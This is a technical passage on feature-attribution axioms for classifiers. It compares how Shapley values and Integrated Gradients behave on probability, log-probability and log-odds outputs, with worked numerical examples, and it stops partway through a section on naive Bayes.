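# Attribution axioms for classifiers with probabilistic outputs

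## Background: axioms for a numerical output, and what a classifier outputs

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model computes a number from the input's features, such as an applicant's income, age and debts, or the pixels of a photograph. An attribution method divides that number among the features, giving a positive share to each feature that raised the output and a negative share to each that lowered it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of a lending model, where attributions measure how much each feature mattered to the decision on one applicant.

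The model computes only the total, so there is no correct division to compare the result with. Researchers have therefore tended to defend a method by its axioms, which are general properties they want any division to have. The usual axioms are written for a model that outputs one real number. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, produces several numbers for the same input, and the axioms apply to each of them separately.

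### Baselines and missing features

A feature can raise an output only relative to a baseline, a reference input usually written x′. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word) for text. The choice of baseline can change the attributions. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) uses the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where f equals 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0), the second feature gets the whole 1, because the first has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both results are correct for their baselines.

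Many methods also need a value function v(S), which is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP method, points out that most models cannot run with missing inputs. The missing values have to be filled in, and three conventions are common.

- In the fixed-baseline form, the missing features take their values from x′.
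- In the marginal form, which Sarpong and Commey call interventional, the missing features take their values from randomly drawn reference inputs, and v(S) is the average output over the draws.
- In the conditional form, v(S) is the average output over only those cases that agree with the input on the features in S. If S contains "owns a house", the other features follow the pattern of house owners.

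The marginal and conditional forms agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee start from the conditional form and assume independence to reduce it to the marginal one. If the model is also linear, they replace the averaging with a single run in which the missing features are set to their means. Real features are rarely independent, so the two forms usually differ.

### The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

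The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it shares out the joint gain of a group of players. For attribution, the players are the features. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how much v changes when feature i arrives, and average that change over all orders. With n features, this gives

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i.

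Integrated Gradients does without sets. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, and at each point along the way it takes the derivative of f with respect to feature i:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt.

An example from Sundararajan and Najmi compares the Shapley value with Integrated Gradients. Let f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), so the attributions sum to 216. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the orders in which the features can be changed from baseline to input. Changing x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 125, and changing it second raises the output from 1 to 216. The average of 125 and 215 is 170, which leaves 46 for x₂. Under Integrated Gradients, the two partial derivatives are equal everywhere on the line from baseline to input, so the attributions are proportional to the change in each feature, 5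 to 1, which gives 180 and 36.

### Five axioms

| Axiom | Statement | Reason for wanting it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) | They then account for the whole change in the output |
| Linearity | The attributions for a·f + b·g are a times those for f plus b times those for g | An average of two models gets the average of their explanations |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects f gets zero | Credit for an unused feature would mislead |
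| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions | Nothing in the model or the comparison tells them apart |
| Implementation invariance | Two models that compute the same function get the same attributions | The explanation should not depend on how someone wired the network |

Completeness is also called efficiency, local accuracy or conservation. When v averages over a distribution, the average output replaces f(x′).

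Integrated Gradients satisfies these axioms. Implementation invariance holds because the method uses only derivatives of f, which depend on the function and not on how it is implemented. Linearity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. A feature that never affects f has derivative zero all along the line, so its attribution is zero. Symmetric features keep equal values along the line, so they have equal derivatives and receive equal attributions. For completeness, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, apply the fundamental theorem of calculus to show that the integrals sum to the change in f from x′ to x. With the Shapley value, completeness already holds within each order of arrival, because the successive changes in v telescope.

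The dummy axiom needs more care because a Shapley value satisfies it with respect to v, and v may depend on a feature that f does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model squares its second feature and ignores the first. In almost all the data, the first feature is 1 and the second is 1 or 2, equally often, but in one very rare case both are 5. The output for that case is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Under the conditional form, learning that either feature is 5 identifies the case, so v rises to 25 whichever feature comes first, and each feature gets half of the difference, about 11.25. With a fixed baseline, the unused feature gets zero. Someone auditing whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature would want the zero, while someone asking which facts let an outsider predict the output might accept the equal split.

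The same paper reports that linearity fails under the conditional form. The failure depends on treating each of the two models as a function of one feature and their sum as a function of two. If all three are treated as functions of both features, linearity holds, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

For a given v, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry together. Shapley proved this in 1953, and people often cite the theorem as a reason to use the method. But it leaves the choice of v open, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that with continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the same four axioms. The original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients has counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair it by adding axioms. Some people also doubt how much the axioms themselves are worth, and *Feature Attribution from First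 Principles* (2025) develops these doubts formally.

### Three meanings of "additive"

The additivity axiom is the case of linearity in which models are added without weights. It requires the explanation of f + g to equal the sum of the explanations of f and g. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom regardless of the internal structure of f and g.

A feature-additive model is one whose output is a sum of functions of one feature each. This property is distinct from the additivity axiom, which also covers models without it, such as the product x₁x₂. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, is feature-additive on the log-odds scale (defined below), and *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) uses this to give a formula for the model's Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee use the term "additive feature attribution methods" for methods whose explanation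 is a sum of one term per feature plus a constant. Such a sum exists even when the model itself is not feature-additive.

Whether a model is feature-additive depends on the scale of its output. The function (x₁ + x₂)³ is not feature-additive, but its cube root, x₁ + x₂, is. The Shapley values for the cube root are 5 and 1, so the first feature's share is 83%, compared with 79% for the original function, with the same input and baseline. Integrated Gradients gives 83% for both because the function depends only on the sum of the features.

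### Regression: units and reference values

The axioms are easy to interpret when a model predicts a quantity. Suppose a model predicts house prices in euros. The derivative with respect to floor area is in euros per square metre, and multiplying it by a difference in square metres gives euros. Shapley values are also in euros, because they are averages of price differences. Completeness then requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the predicted price and a baseline price. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, present attributions in the unit of the prediction as the main attraction of attribution for regression. For example, if a model predicts a molecule's energy in joules, attribution can show how much energy the model assigns to each part of the molecule. They therefore prefer methods that satisfy completeness over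 methods that only measure sensitivity.

Their other theme is the reference value, the output against which someone wants the prediction explained. For example, if someone asks why the predicted energy is 2,500 kJ/mol rather than an expected 1,000 kJ/mol, the amount to divide is 1,500 kJ/mol. The reference value is an output, while the baseline is an input, so finding a baseline that produces the reference value takes some care.

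Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells at the higher price. With a baseline of zero for both offers, the Shapley value gives the bidders 650 and 450. A seller who would not have sold below 1,000 might instead want to know who is responsible for the extra 100. Subtracting 1,000 from the price does not help, because the methods use differences in price, and a constant cancels from each difference. The seller needs a baseline at which the price is 1,000, and there are many. If both bidders offer 1,000 at the baseline, the Shapley value credits the first with 100 and the second with nothing, as the seller would expect. If the first offers nothing and the second 1,000, they get 150 and −50, which also add up to 100. Letzgus and colleagues warn that picking one such baseline can bias the explanation, and suggest averaging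 over several as a partial remedy.

Letzgus and colleagues argue that explaining only the yes-or-no decision, whether the price P exceeds 1,000, does not avoid the problem. P, P²/1000 and tanh(P − 1000) + 1000 all cross 1,000 at the same place, so they support the same decision, but they differ elsewhere. Attributions for the wrong function would misstate what each bidder contributed. In an auction the right function is obviously P, since that is what the seller is paid.

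### What a classifier outputs

A classifier has a whole collection of functions that agree on the decision, and none of them gets paid out. A typical neural network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ),

with one term in the denominator for each class. From the probability one can go on to its logarithm, the log-probability, which most classifiers use in training, or to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which compares the class with all the others taken together. With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits.

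Take a network that labels photographs as cat, dog or fox. For one photograph its logits are 2, 1 and 0; for the baseline image all three are 0. These are the four candidates for "the output for cat", with natural logarithms:

| Explained output | Photograph | Baseline | Amount to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Log-probability | −0.41 | −1.10 | 0.69 |
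| Log-odds | 0.69 | −0.69 | 1.38 |

Completeness holds in every row, but the attributions must add up to a different number in each. The rows also differ by more than a scale factor. The cat logit contains no information about the dog and fox logits, and adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change any of the probabilities.

The curve from log-odds to probability is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so a large change in the log-odds of a confident prediction can barely change its probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of fast single-pass decision models, describes a medical triage note with two warning signs that largely repeat each other. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper treats the small change in probability as an artefact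 and computes Shapley values on log-odds instead. This is reasonable for finding out what evidence the model picked up. For a nurse who wants to know how much the stated risk depends on that one sign, the 0.046 drop in probability is useful, and the change in log-odds exaggerates the effect.

One must also choose whether to average log-odds or probabilities. Suppose that, with some features missing, the log-odds could be 0 or 4 with equal probability. Their average is 2. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) calculates that averaging the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. So "the Shapley value of the log-odds" is still ambiguous under the marginal and conditional forms unless one specifies the scale used for averaging. A fixed baseline avoids this ambiguity because it involves no averaging.

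The founding papers did not settle on one output to explain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define the network as a function with values between 0 and 1, and recommend a baseline at which the prediction is near zero. How near makes little difference if the output is a probability, since the attributions for a prediction of 0.9 sum to about 0.9 whether the baseline prediction is 0.001 or 0.00001. If the output is a log-probability, the sum rises from 6.8 to 11.4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also consider one entry of the probability vector, while Sundararajan and Najmi refer only to the "score" of a class. Letzgus and colleagues mention in passing that it is more convenient to explain the evidence before it is converted to a probability. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on classifying financial text, explains each class probability separately and uses linearity to explain the difference between two of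 them.

Sarpong and Commey define f, the output to be explained, as the logit of the class in question when there are more than two classes. They organise the field around five choices that authors often leave unstated. These are the value function, the reference, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs that some methods sample, and the conservation rule by which other methods pass a quantity back through the layers of a network. The explained output is not one of the five, although they make naming it (logit, probability or something else) the first item on their reporting checklist, and they advise anyone comparing two methods to check first that both explain the same number. Their large table of methods against axioms takes f as given, so it doesn't show how changing f from a logit to a probability affects an axiom.

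### Calibration and temperature scaling

Letzgus and colleagues consider most classifier outputs too abstract for a user to interpret, and observe that attributions of them are often used as little more than pictures. Probabilities have the advantage that one can compare them with what happens. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p for a class, a fraction p belong to that class. For example, predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time (*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, 2026).

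Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer classification errors. They found temperature scaling to be a surprisingly effective remedy. This method divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax. Practitioners choose T on held-out data to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In the example above, T = 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.67 to 0.51, whereas a T below 1 would raise it.

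Dividing by T never changes the order of the classes, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, its accuracy cannot fall. The logarithm of the ratio between any two class probabilities is also divided by T, so with two classes the log-odds z becomes z/T. Platt scaling, an older two-class method, replaces z by az + b, so it can also shift the log-odds; *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives both formulas. For problems with many classes, there are methods with more parameters, such as vector and matrix scaling, but *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of such corrections, calls temperature scaling arguably the most widely used.

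A calibrated probability is thus the classifier output most like a price in euros, because it can be checked against what happens. This raises two questions. The first is which properties in the table of axioms carry over from one output to another, and what they mean there. The second is whether calibration, which compares a total with a frequency, can provide any check on an attribution, which divides that total among features.

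## Proofs for two classes: probability, log-probability and log-odds compared

With two classes, every axiom in the table carries over to the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds if we explain each output separately. This is because the proofs require only a real-valued function. The dummy axiom means almost the same thing for all three outputs, but completeness and linearity describe different facts about the classifier for each one.

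In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) choose a class and divide among the features the difference between the classifier's output for that class and its average when no features are known. To apply Shapley's theorem, they only have to check that this difference is zero for the empty set of features, which it is by construction. Their definition of a classifier also covers those that give each class a rank or a score, and the same proof applies. They explain what completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom mean for a classifier, but not additivity, the axiom whose meaning depends most on the output.

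The values do have to be finite. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate their method with the logical function OR, which is 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 3/4. At the input (1, 1), each feature gets 1/8, half the difference between the output of 1 and this average. This example has no attributions on the log-odds scale, because a probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. The same can happen with a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees and gives a probability of 1 when all of them do.

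From here on, z is the log-odds of the chosen class and p is its probability, so p = σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and log p by 1 − p times as much. Seldon's *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models*, a tutorial on classifying wines, uses the factor p(1 − p) to turn a model's coefficients into effects on the probability for one wine. The log-probability behaves like the probability when p is close to 1, because the two factors are then nearly equal, and like the log-odds when p is close to 0, because 1 − p is then nearly 1.

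### Completeness

Take a model with three features and

z = 1 + 2x₁ − 1.8x₂ + 4x₃,

and explain the input (1, 1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0, 0). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds whatever the other features are, so its Shapley value on log-odds is 2. The other two features get −1.8 and 4. The three sum to 4.2, which is the rise in log-odds from 1 to 5.2. Meanwhile the probability rises from 0.7311 to 0.9945 and the log-probability from −0.3133 to −0.0055, so attributions for those outputs must sum to 0.263 and 0.308.

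According to the SHAP documentation, users should apply the sigmoid to the sum of the log-odds attributions and the base term, which gives the right probability. Applying the sigmoid to each attribution separately does not give correct probability attributions. The results are 0.88, 0.14 and 0.98, which add up to about 2 instead of 0.263, and a feature with no effect would get σ(0) = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each result maps zero to zero, but the sum is then 0.505.

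A log-odds attribution does convert exactly into a factor on the odds, p/(1 − p), because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. In the example, the odds start at 2.72, and the three features multiply them by 7.39, 0.165 and 54.6. The final odds are about 181, which is a probability of 0.9945.

Confusion about the scale is common. asstergi (2018), a SHAP user, asked the developers why a classifier's base value and output were both outside the range from 0 to 1. The reply was that the values were log-odds, and that the plotting function could relabel its axis in probabilities. Relabelling the axis doesn't turn the bars into probability attributions, because each bar keeps its length in log-odds and the change in probability between its ends depends on its position in the stack.

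The log-probability has its own use in finding errors. Most classifiers train on log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct class. If the chosen class is the correct one, the attributions of the loss are therefore the log-probability attributions with their signs reversed. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tried this on a model that predicts death from American health-survey data. They trained it on surveys from 1999 to 2008 and then, in two later rounds, recorded body weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The attributions of the prediction kept much the same shape as in training, so the error was easy to miss. The error was visible in the loss attributions for weight among people who had died, but not among survivors, because higher weight lowers the model's predicted risk of death and the inflated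 weights only made its correct predictions more confident.

### The base term

With a reference distribution, the base term is an average, so it also depends on the scale used for averaging. The log-odds of 0 and 4 from the earlier example average to 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the two probabilities average to 0.74.

This can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose those two cases are the reference distribution, and the case to explain has log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. It is 0.5 below the average in log-odds and 0.08 above the average in probability. If the model has only one feature, its attribution must equal the whole difference, which is −0.5 for log-odds and +0.08 for probability. Both are correct. The signs differ, even though the two outputs always rise and fall together, because the average log-odds does not correspond to the average probability.

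Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, work out the size of this gap for a model with two independent, normally distributed features. If the average log-odds is zero, there is no gap, because the sigmoid curve is symmetric about that point. If the average is positive, most cases lie where the curve flattens out, and the average probability falls below the sigmoid of the average log-odds. When the average log-odds is 2 and the features' contributions have standard deviations of 2 and 1, their approximation gives an average probability of about 0.77, while the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88. They expect the gap to matter most when one class is much more common than the other, as in most data on loan defaults or rare diseases.

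The effect is clearest for an input whose two features both have exactly average values. In Kumar and Chandran's model, both features get zero attribution on log-odds and positive attribution on probability. Learning that a feature is average leaves the expected log-odds unchanged, but it rules out extreme values, which raises the expected probability on this part of the curve.

A hybrid of the two averages the probabilities and converts the result back to log-odds, which gave 1.05 in the earlier example. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives a good reason for it. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, their average over all applicants who share certain facts is the actual risk of default given those facts. The log-odds of that average are what an analyst who knew only those facts should state, whereas an average of log-odds has no such interpretation.

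SHAP's KernelSHAP routine, which needs only the model's outputs, uses the hybrid when users give it probabilities and choose the logit link. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* recommends that setting partly because it needs no extra queries to the model. SHAP's routine for tree models averages the log-odds when it explains a boosted model's raw output. The two routines can therefore have different base terms, 1.05 and 2, for the same model and reference data, even though both return attributions in log-odds.

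The hybrid's drawback is that it is not linear in the log-odds. Doubling the model's log-odds, so that the two reference cases have 0 and 8, raises the base term only from 1.05 to 1.10. The attributions still satisfy all of Shapley's axioms with respect to v, but v for a sum of two models is no longer the sum of their separate v's.

### Linearity and ensembles

Linearity is about combining models, so its practical meaning depends on how people combine them. Sundararajan and Najmi motivate it with a forest of trees, whose prediction is the average of the trees' predictions. If the trees output probabilities, linearity on the probability scale guarantees that the forest's attributions are the average of the trees' attributions. In boosting, each tree adds a score to those of the earlier trees and the total is the log-odds, so linearity on log-odds is the useful guarantee. The outputs listed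 in the SHAP documentation match this division, with probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests and log-odds by default for the popular boosting packages XGBoost and LightGBM.

On the log-probability scale, the linearity axiom applies to products of probabilities. Suppose a shop predicts whether a visitor will click on an advertisement and then buy something. The probability of both is the probability of a click times the probability of a purchase given a click. The logarithms add, so by linearity a feature's log-probability attribution for the joint event is the sum of its attributions for the click and for the purchase given a click.

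One of these guarantees does not imply another, as can be proved with a single feature. Let model A have log-odds of 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input, and model B have log-odds of 0 at both. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone determines its attribution. On log-odds, the attribution is 4 for A and 0 for B, averaging 2. On probability, it is 0.482 for A and 0 for B, averaging 0.241. Linearity requires the combined model's attribution to equal the corresponding average.

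| How one combines A and B | Attribution on log-odds (average is 2) | Attribution on probability (average is 0.241) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 1.05 | 0.241 |
| Average the log-odds | 2 | 0.381 |

Each output passes only for its own kind of ensemble. Any method that satisfies completeness must give these numbers, so no such method can avoid the two failures. If log-odds attributions are computed for every member of a probability-averaging ensemble and then averaged, the result doesn't add up to the ensemble's change in log-odds.

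If one multiplies the probabilities of several models class by class, the results for the two classes no longer sum to 1. Taking the square root of the product for A and B at the input gives 0.701 for the class and 0.095 for its alternative. Dividing both by their sum restores a proper probability, 0.881, but that sum depends on the input, so the log-probability attributions are no longer the averages of those for A and B. The log-odds attributions are still averages, because the sum cancels from the ratio of the two classes. For two classes, multiplying probabilities and renormalising is the same as adding log-odds, so the second row of the table gives the same probability, σ(2) = 0.881.

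### The two classes together

Linearity also implies that a feature's probability attributions for "yes" and "no" sum to zero, because the two probabilities always sum to 1 and every feature gets zero attribution for a constant function. With more than two classes, a feature's probability attributions sum to zero over all the classes for the same reason. With only two classes, its log-odds attributions also sum to zero, because the log-odds of "no" is minus the log-odds of "yes".

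The log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" do not have a constant sum, but their difference is the log-odds. A feature's log-probability attribution for "no" is therefore its log-probability attribution for "yes" minus its log-odds attribution. In the three-feature model, the log-probability attributions for "yes" are 0.252, −0.329 and 0.385, as a later calculation shows, and the log-odds attributions are 2, −1.8 and 4, so the attributions for "no" are −1.748, 1.471 and −3.615. The first feature raises the log-probability of "yes" by about 0.25 and lowers that of "no" by about seven times as much, so explaining only "yes" would leave out most of the feature's effect.

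### The other axioms

The dummy axiom transfers unchanged. The sigmoid and the logarithm are both strictly increasing, so a feature that never affects one of the three outputs never affects the others. By the same reasoning, symmetry transfers because if swapping two features never changes p, it never changes z. Implementation invariance also transfers, since two networks with the same probabilities for every input have the same log-odds.

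The converse of the dummy axiom does not hold. A feature that affects the model can get zero attribution on one output because its effects cancel, and they need not cancel on another. Let the log-odds be z = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Changing x₁ first raises the log-odds from 0 to 2, and changing it second lowers them from 3 to 1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is zero. In probability, the rise is 0.381 and the fall is 0.222, so the Shapley value is 0.080. A zero is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a feature, and an auditor should check more than one output before relying on it.

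Lundberg and Lee use another property, consistency, in place of some of Shapley's axioms. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. The Shapley value has this property on every output, but whether the contribution has grown can depend on the output. For example, suppose the model changes from z = 2x₁ to z = 3 + 3x₁. The effect of moving x₁ from 0 to 1 rises from 2 to 3 on the log-odds but drops from 0.381 to 0.045 on the probability, because the new model's probability is already 0.953 at the baseline. The attribution rises for the log-odds and falls for the probability, and both changes satisfy consistency.

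The table collects these results for Shapley values with a fixed baseline or with averaging on the scale of the output itself.

| Property | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The sum is a difference between probabilities | The sum is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability changes | The sum is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change |
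| Base term with a reference distribution | Average probability | Average log-probability | Average log-odds |
| Linearity | Covers averages of probabilities, as in random forests | Covers products of probabilities that nobody has renormalised | Covers sums of scores, as in boosted trees |
| Dummy | Zero for any feature the model never uses | Zero for the same features | Zero for the same features |
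| Symmetry | Equal shares for interchangeable features | Equal shares for the same features | Equal shares for the same features |
| Implementation invariance | Holds for networks with equal probabilities | Holds for the same networks | Holds for the same networks |
| Consistency | Compares effects on p | Compares effects on log p | Compares effects on z |
| Attributions for the other class | The same numbers with opposite signs | Need a separate calculation | The same numbers with opposite signs |

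With a reference distribution, the results in the dummy and symmetry rows both require the marginal form. The symmetry result also requires the distribution to be symmetric in the two features.

### The three-feature example in full

None of the axioms guarantees that features keep their order of importance from one output to another. The order changes, for example, in the model z = 1 + 2x₁ − 1.8x₂ + 4x₃, which is feature-additive on log-odds. A Shapley calculation for the input (1, 1, 1) with the fixed baseline (0, 0, 0) needs the output at all eight combinations of 0s and 1s.

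| Features set to 1 | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7311 | −0.3133 |
| x₁ | 3.0 | 0.9526 | −0.0486 |
| x₂ | −0.8 | 0.3100 | −1.1711 |
| x₃ | 5.0 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.2 | 0.7685 | −0.2633 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 7.0 | 0.9991 | −0.0009 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 3.2 | 0.9608 | −0.0400 |
| All three | 5.2 | 0.9945 | −0.0055 |

In a random order of three features, any given feature comes first with probability 1/3 and last with probability 1/3. The remaining 1/3 is divided equally between the two cases in which exactly one other feature precedes it. For x₁ on the probability scale this gives

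(1/3)(0.2215) + (1/6)(0.4585) + (1/6)(0.0058) + (1/3)(0.0337) = 0.162.

The numbers in brackets are the rises in probability when x₁ comes first, after x₂, after x₃ and last. The corresponding calculation for x₂ is

(1/3)(−0.4210) + (1/6)(−0.1840) + (1/6)(−0.0325) + (1/3)(−0.0046) = −0.178,

where the middle terms are for x₂ after x₁ and after x₃. The third feature gets 0.279, and the total is 0.263, as completeness requires. The same weights applied to the last column give 0.252, −0.329 and 0.385, with a total of 0.308.

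So x₁ has the larger effect on log-odds (2 against 1.8), but x₂ has the larger effect on both of the other outputs. Most of this difference comes from the terms in which a feature is added first. Starting from log-odds of 1, a rise of 2 moves into the flat part of the sigmoid and adds 0.22 to the probability, while a fall of 1.8 crosses the steep middle and subtracts 0.42. The term in which x₂ comes after both x₁ and x₃ is small, because the probability is then so close to 1 that lowering the log-odds by 1.8 reduces it by less than half a percentage point. A high enough temperature would restore the log-odds ranking, because it would shrink the log-odds to a short range over which the sigmoid is almost straight.

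The reversal can be much larger when a feature's effect is huge but rare. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, uses a made-up model that adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. A was above its threshold in about half of the 500 random reference cases, and B in 6%. For an input where both features are 0, the attributions on log-odds are −0.506 for A and −6.0 for B. On probability they are −0.113 and −0.027. B's attribution is smaller than A's on probability because an extra 100 units of log-odds can raise the probability from 0.5 to 1 at most, and does so in only a few reference cases.

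### Integrated Gradients on the same model

Integrated Gradients does not swap x₁ and x₂. Write wᵢ for the coefficient of feature i, Δz for the total change in log-odds and Δp for the total change in probability. By the chain rule, the derivative of p with respect to xᵢ is σ′(z)wᵢ. Along the straight line from baseline to input, z moves evenly from its starting value z₀ to z₀ + Δz. The attribution on probability is therefore

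IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ σ′(z₀ + tΔz) dt = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Δp/Δz.

The first factor is the log-odds attribution, and the second is the same for every feature. If Δz is zero, the second factor becomes σ′(z₀). Here Δp/Δz is 0.263/4.2, or about 0.063, and multiplying the log-odds attributions 2, −1.8 and 4 by it gives probability attributions of 0.125, −0.113 and 0.251. For log-probability, the second factor is 0.308/4.2.

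| Method and output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, log-odds | 2 | −1.8 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Shapley, probability | 0.162 | −0.178 | 0.279 | 0.263 |
| Integrated Gradients, probability | 0.125 | −0.113 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Shapley, log-probability | 0.252 | −0.329 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| Integrated Gradients, log-probability | 0.147 | −0.132 | 0.293 | 0.308 |

The two methods disagree because they evaluate the model at different inputs. The Shapley value uses the input with only x₂ set to 1, where the probability is 0.31. Integrated Gradients changes all the features together, and the probability never falls below 0.73 along its path, so it misses the region where x₂ lowers the probability most. Whether it should include that region depends on whether such an input could plausibly occur, which the axioms don't address.

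An axiom that Sundararajan and Najmi call proportionality accounts for the constant ratios. If a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. In the example, with 2x₁, −1.8x₂ and 4x₃ as the features, the log-odds depend only on their sum, and so do the probability and log-probability, which can be computed from the log-odds. The Shapley value does not satisfy proportionality, so its ratios can vary between outputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also use proportionality, along with other axioms, to repair the uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients.

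Other methods apply the same factor directly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through a neural network layer by layer. At a sigmoid, its Rescale rule multiplies each contribution by the change in the sigmoid's output divided by the change in its input, which is Δp/Δz for the three-feature model.

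Chen and colleagues extend the rule to chains of different kinds of models. They explain the log-odds against one baseline case, multiply the attributions by Δp/Δz for that case, and average the results over many baseline cases. Completeness still holds because each factor converts a total change in log-odds into the matching change in probability. They present the result only as an approximation to the Shapley value. In this example, their method would give 0.125, −0.113 and 0.251, with x₁ ahead of x₂. In the open-source explanation library Interpret-Community, the *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* likewise describes its "probability" option as an approximate scaling of log-odds values. A user who wants to know which feature matters most for the probability needs to know which calculation the software performs, and checking the sum cannot reveal this.

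Shrikumar and colleagues advise against explaining the sigmoid's output, because they consider the resulting scores misleading for anyone comparing them across inputs. They compute contributions to the log-odds instead. Suppose the log-odds are z = x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero. At the input (50, 0) the probability is practically 1, and the attributions are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. At (100, 100) the probability is still practically 1, but each feature gets 0.25. The contribution of x₁ to the log-odds has doubled, while its attribution has halved. Using the log-odds is sensible if the scores are supposed to measure evidence. If they are supposed to divide credit for the rise in probability from 0.5 to 1, an equal split at (100, 100) is fair, because either feature alone would have been enough.

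The single rescaling factor requires the log-odds to be linear in the features, not just additive. Let z = 4x₁ + 4x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature 4 on log-odds. On probability it gives about 0.35 to x₁ and 0.15 to x₂, because the squared term rises mostly late on the path, when the probability is already close to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.25 on probability, because it uses only the features' baseline and input values, and switching either feature from one to the other has the same effect.

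## Models with a known additive form: naive Bayes, logistic and probit

For most classifiers, we cannot tell in advance on which scale, if any, the features act separately. For a few simple models, we can find the scale from the formula. Naive Bayes and logistic regression are feature-additive in log-odds, and the probit model is feature-additive on the probit scale. On the additive scale, a feature's contribution does not depend on the other features, so any dependence on another scale must come from the change of scale.

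### Naive Bayes and the weight of evidence

Naive Bayes learns how common each feature value is within each class. It treats the features as independent within a class, so the probability of a whole input x, given class 1, is the product of the separate probabilities P(xᵢ | 1). By Bayes' rule,

P(1 | x) = P(1) × P(x₁ | 1) × … × P(xₙ | 1) / P(x).

The formula for class 0 has the same denominator. Dividing the formula for class 1 by the one for class 0 removes P(x), and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

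log-odds = log( P(1) / P(0) ) + Σ log( P(xᵢ | 1) / P(xᵢ | 0) ).

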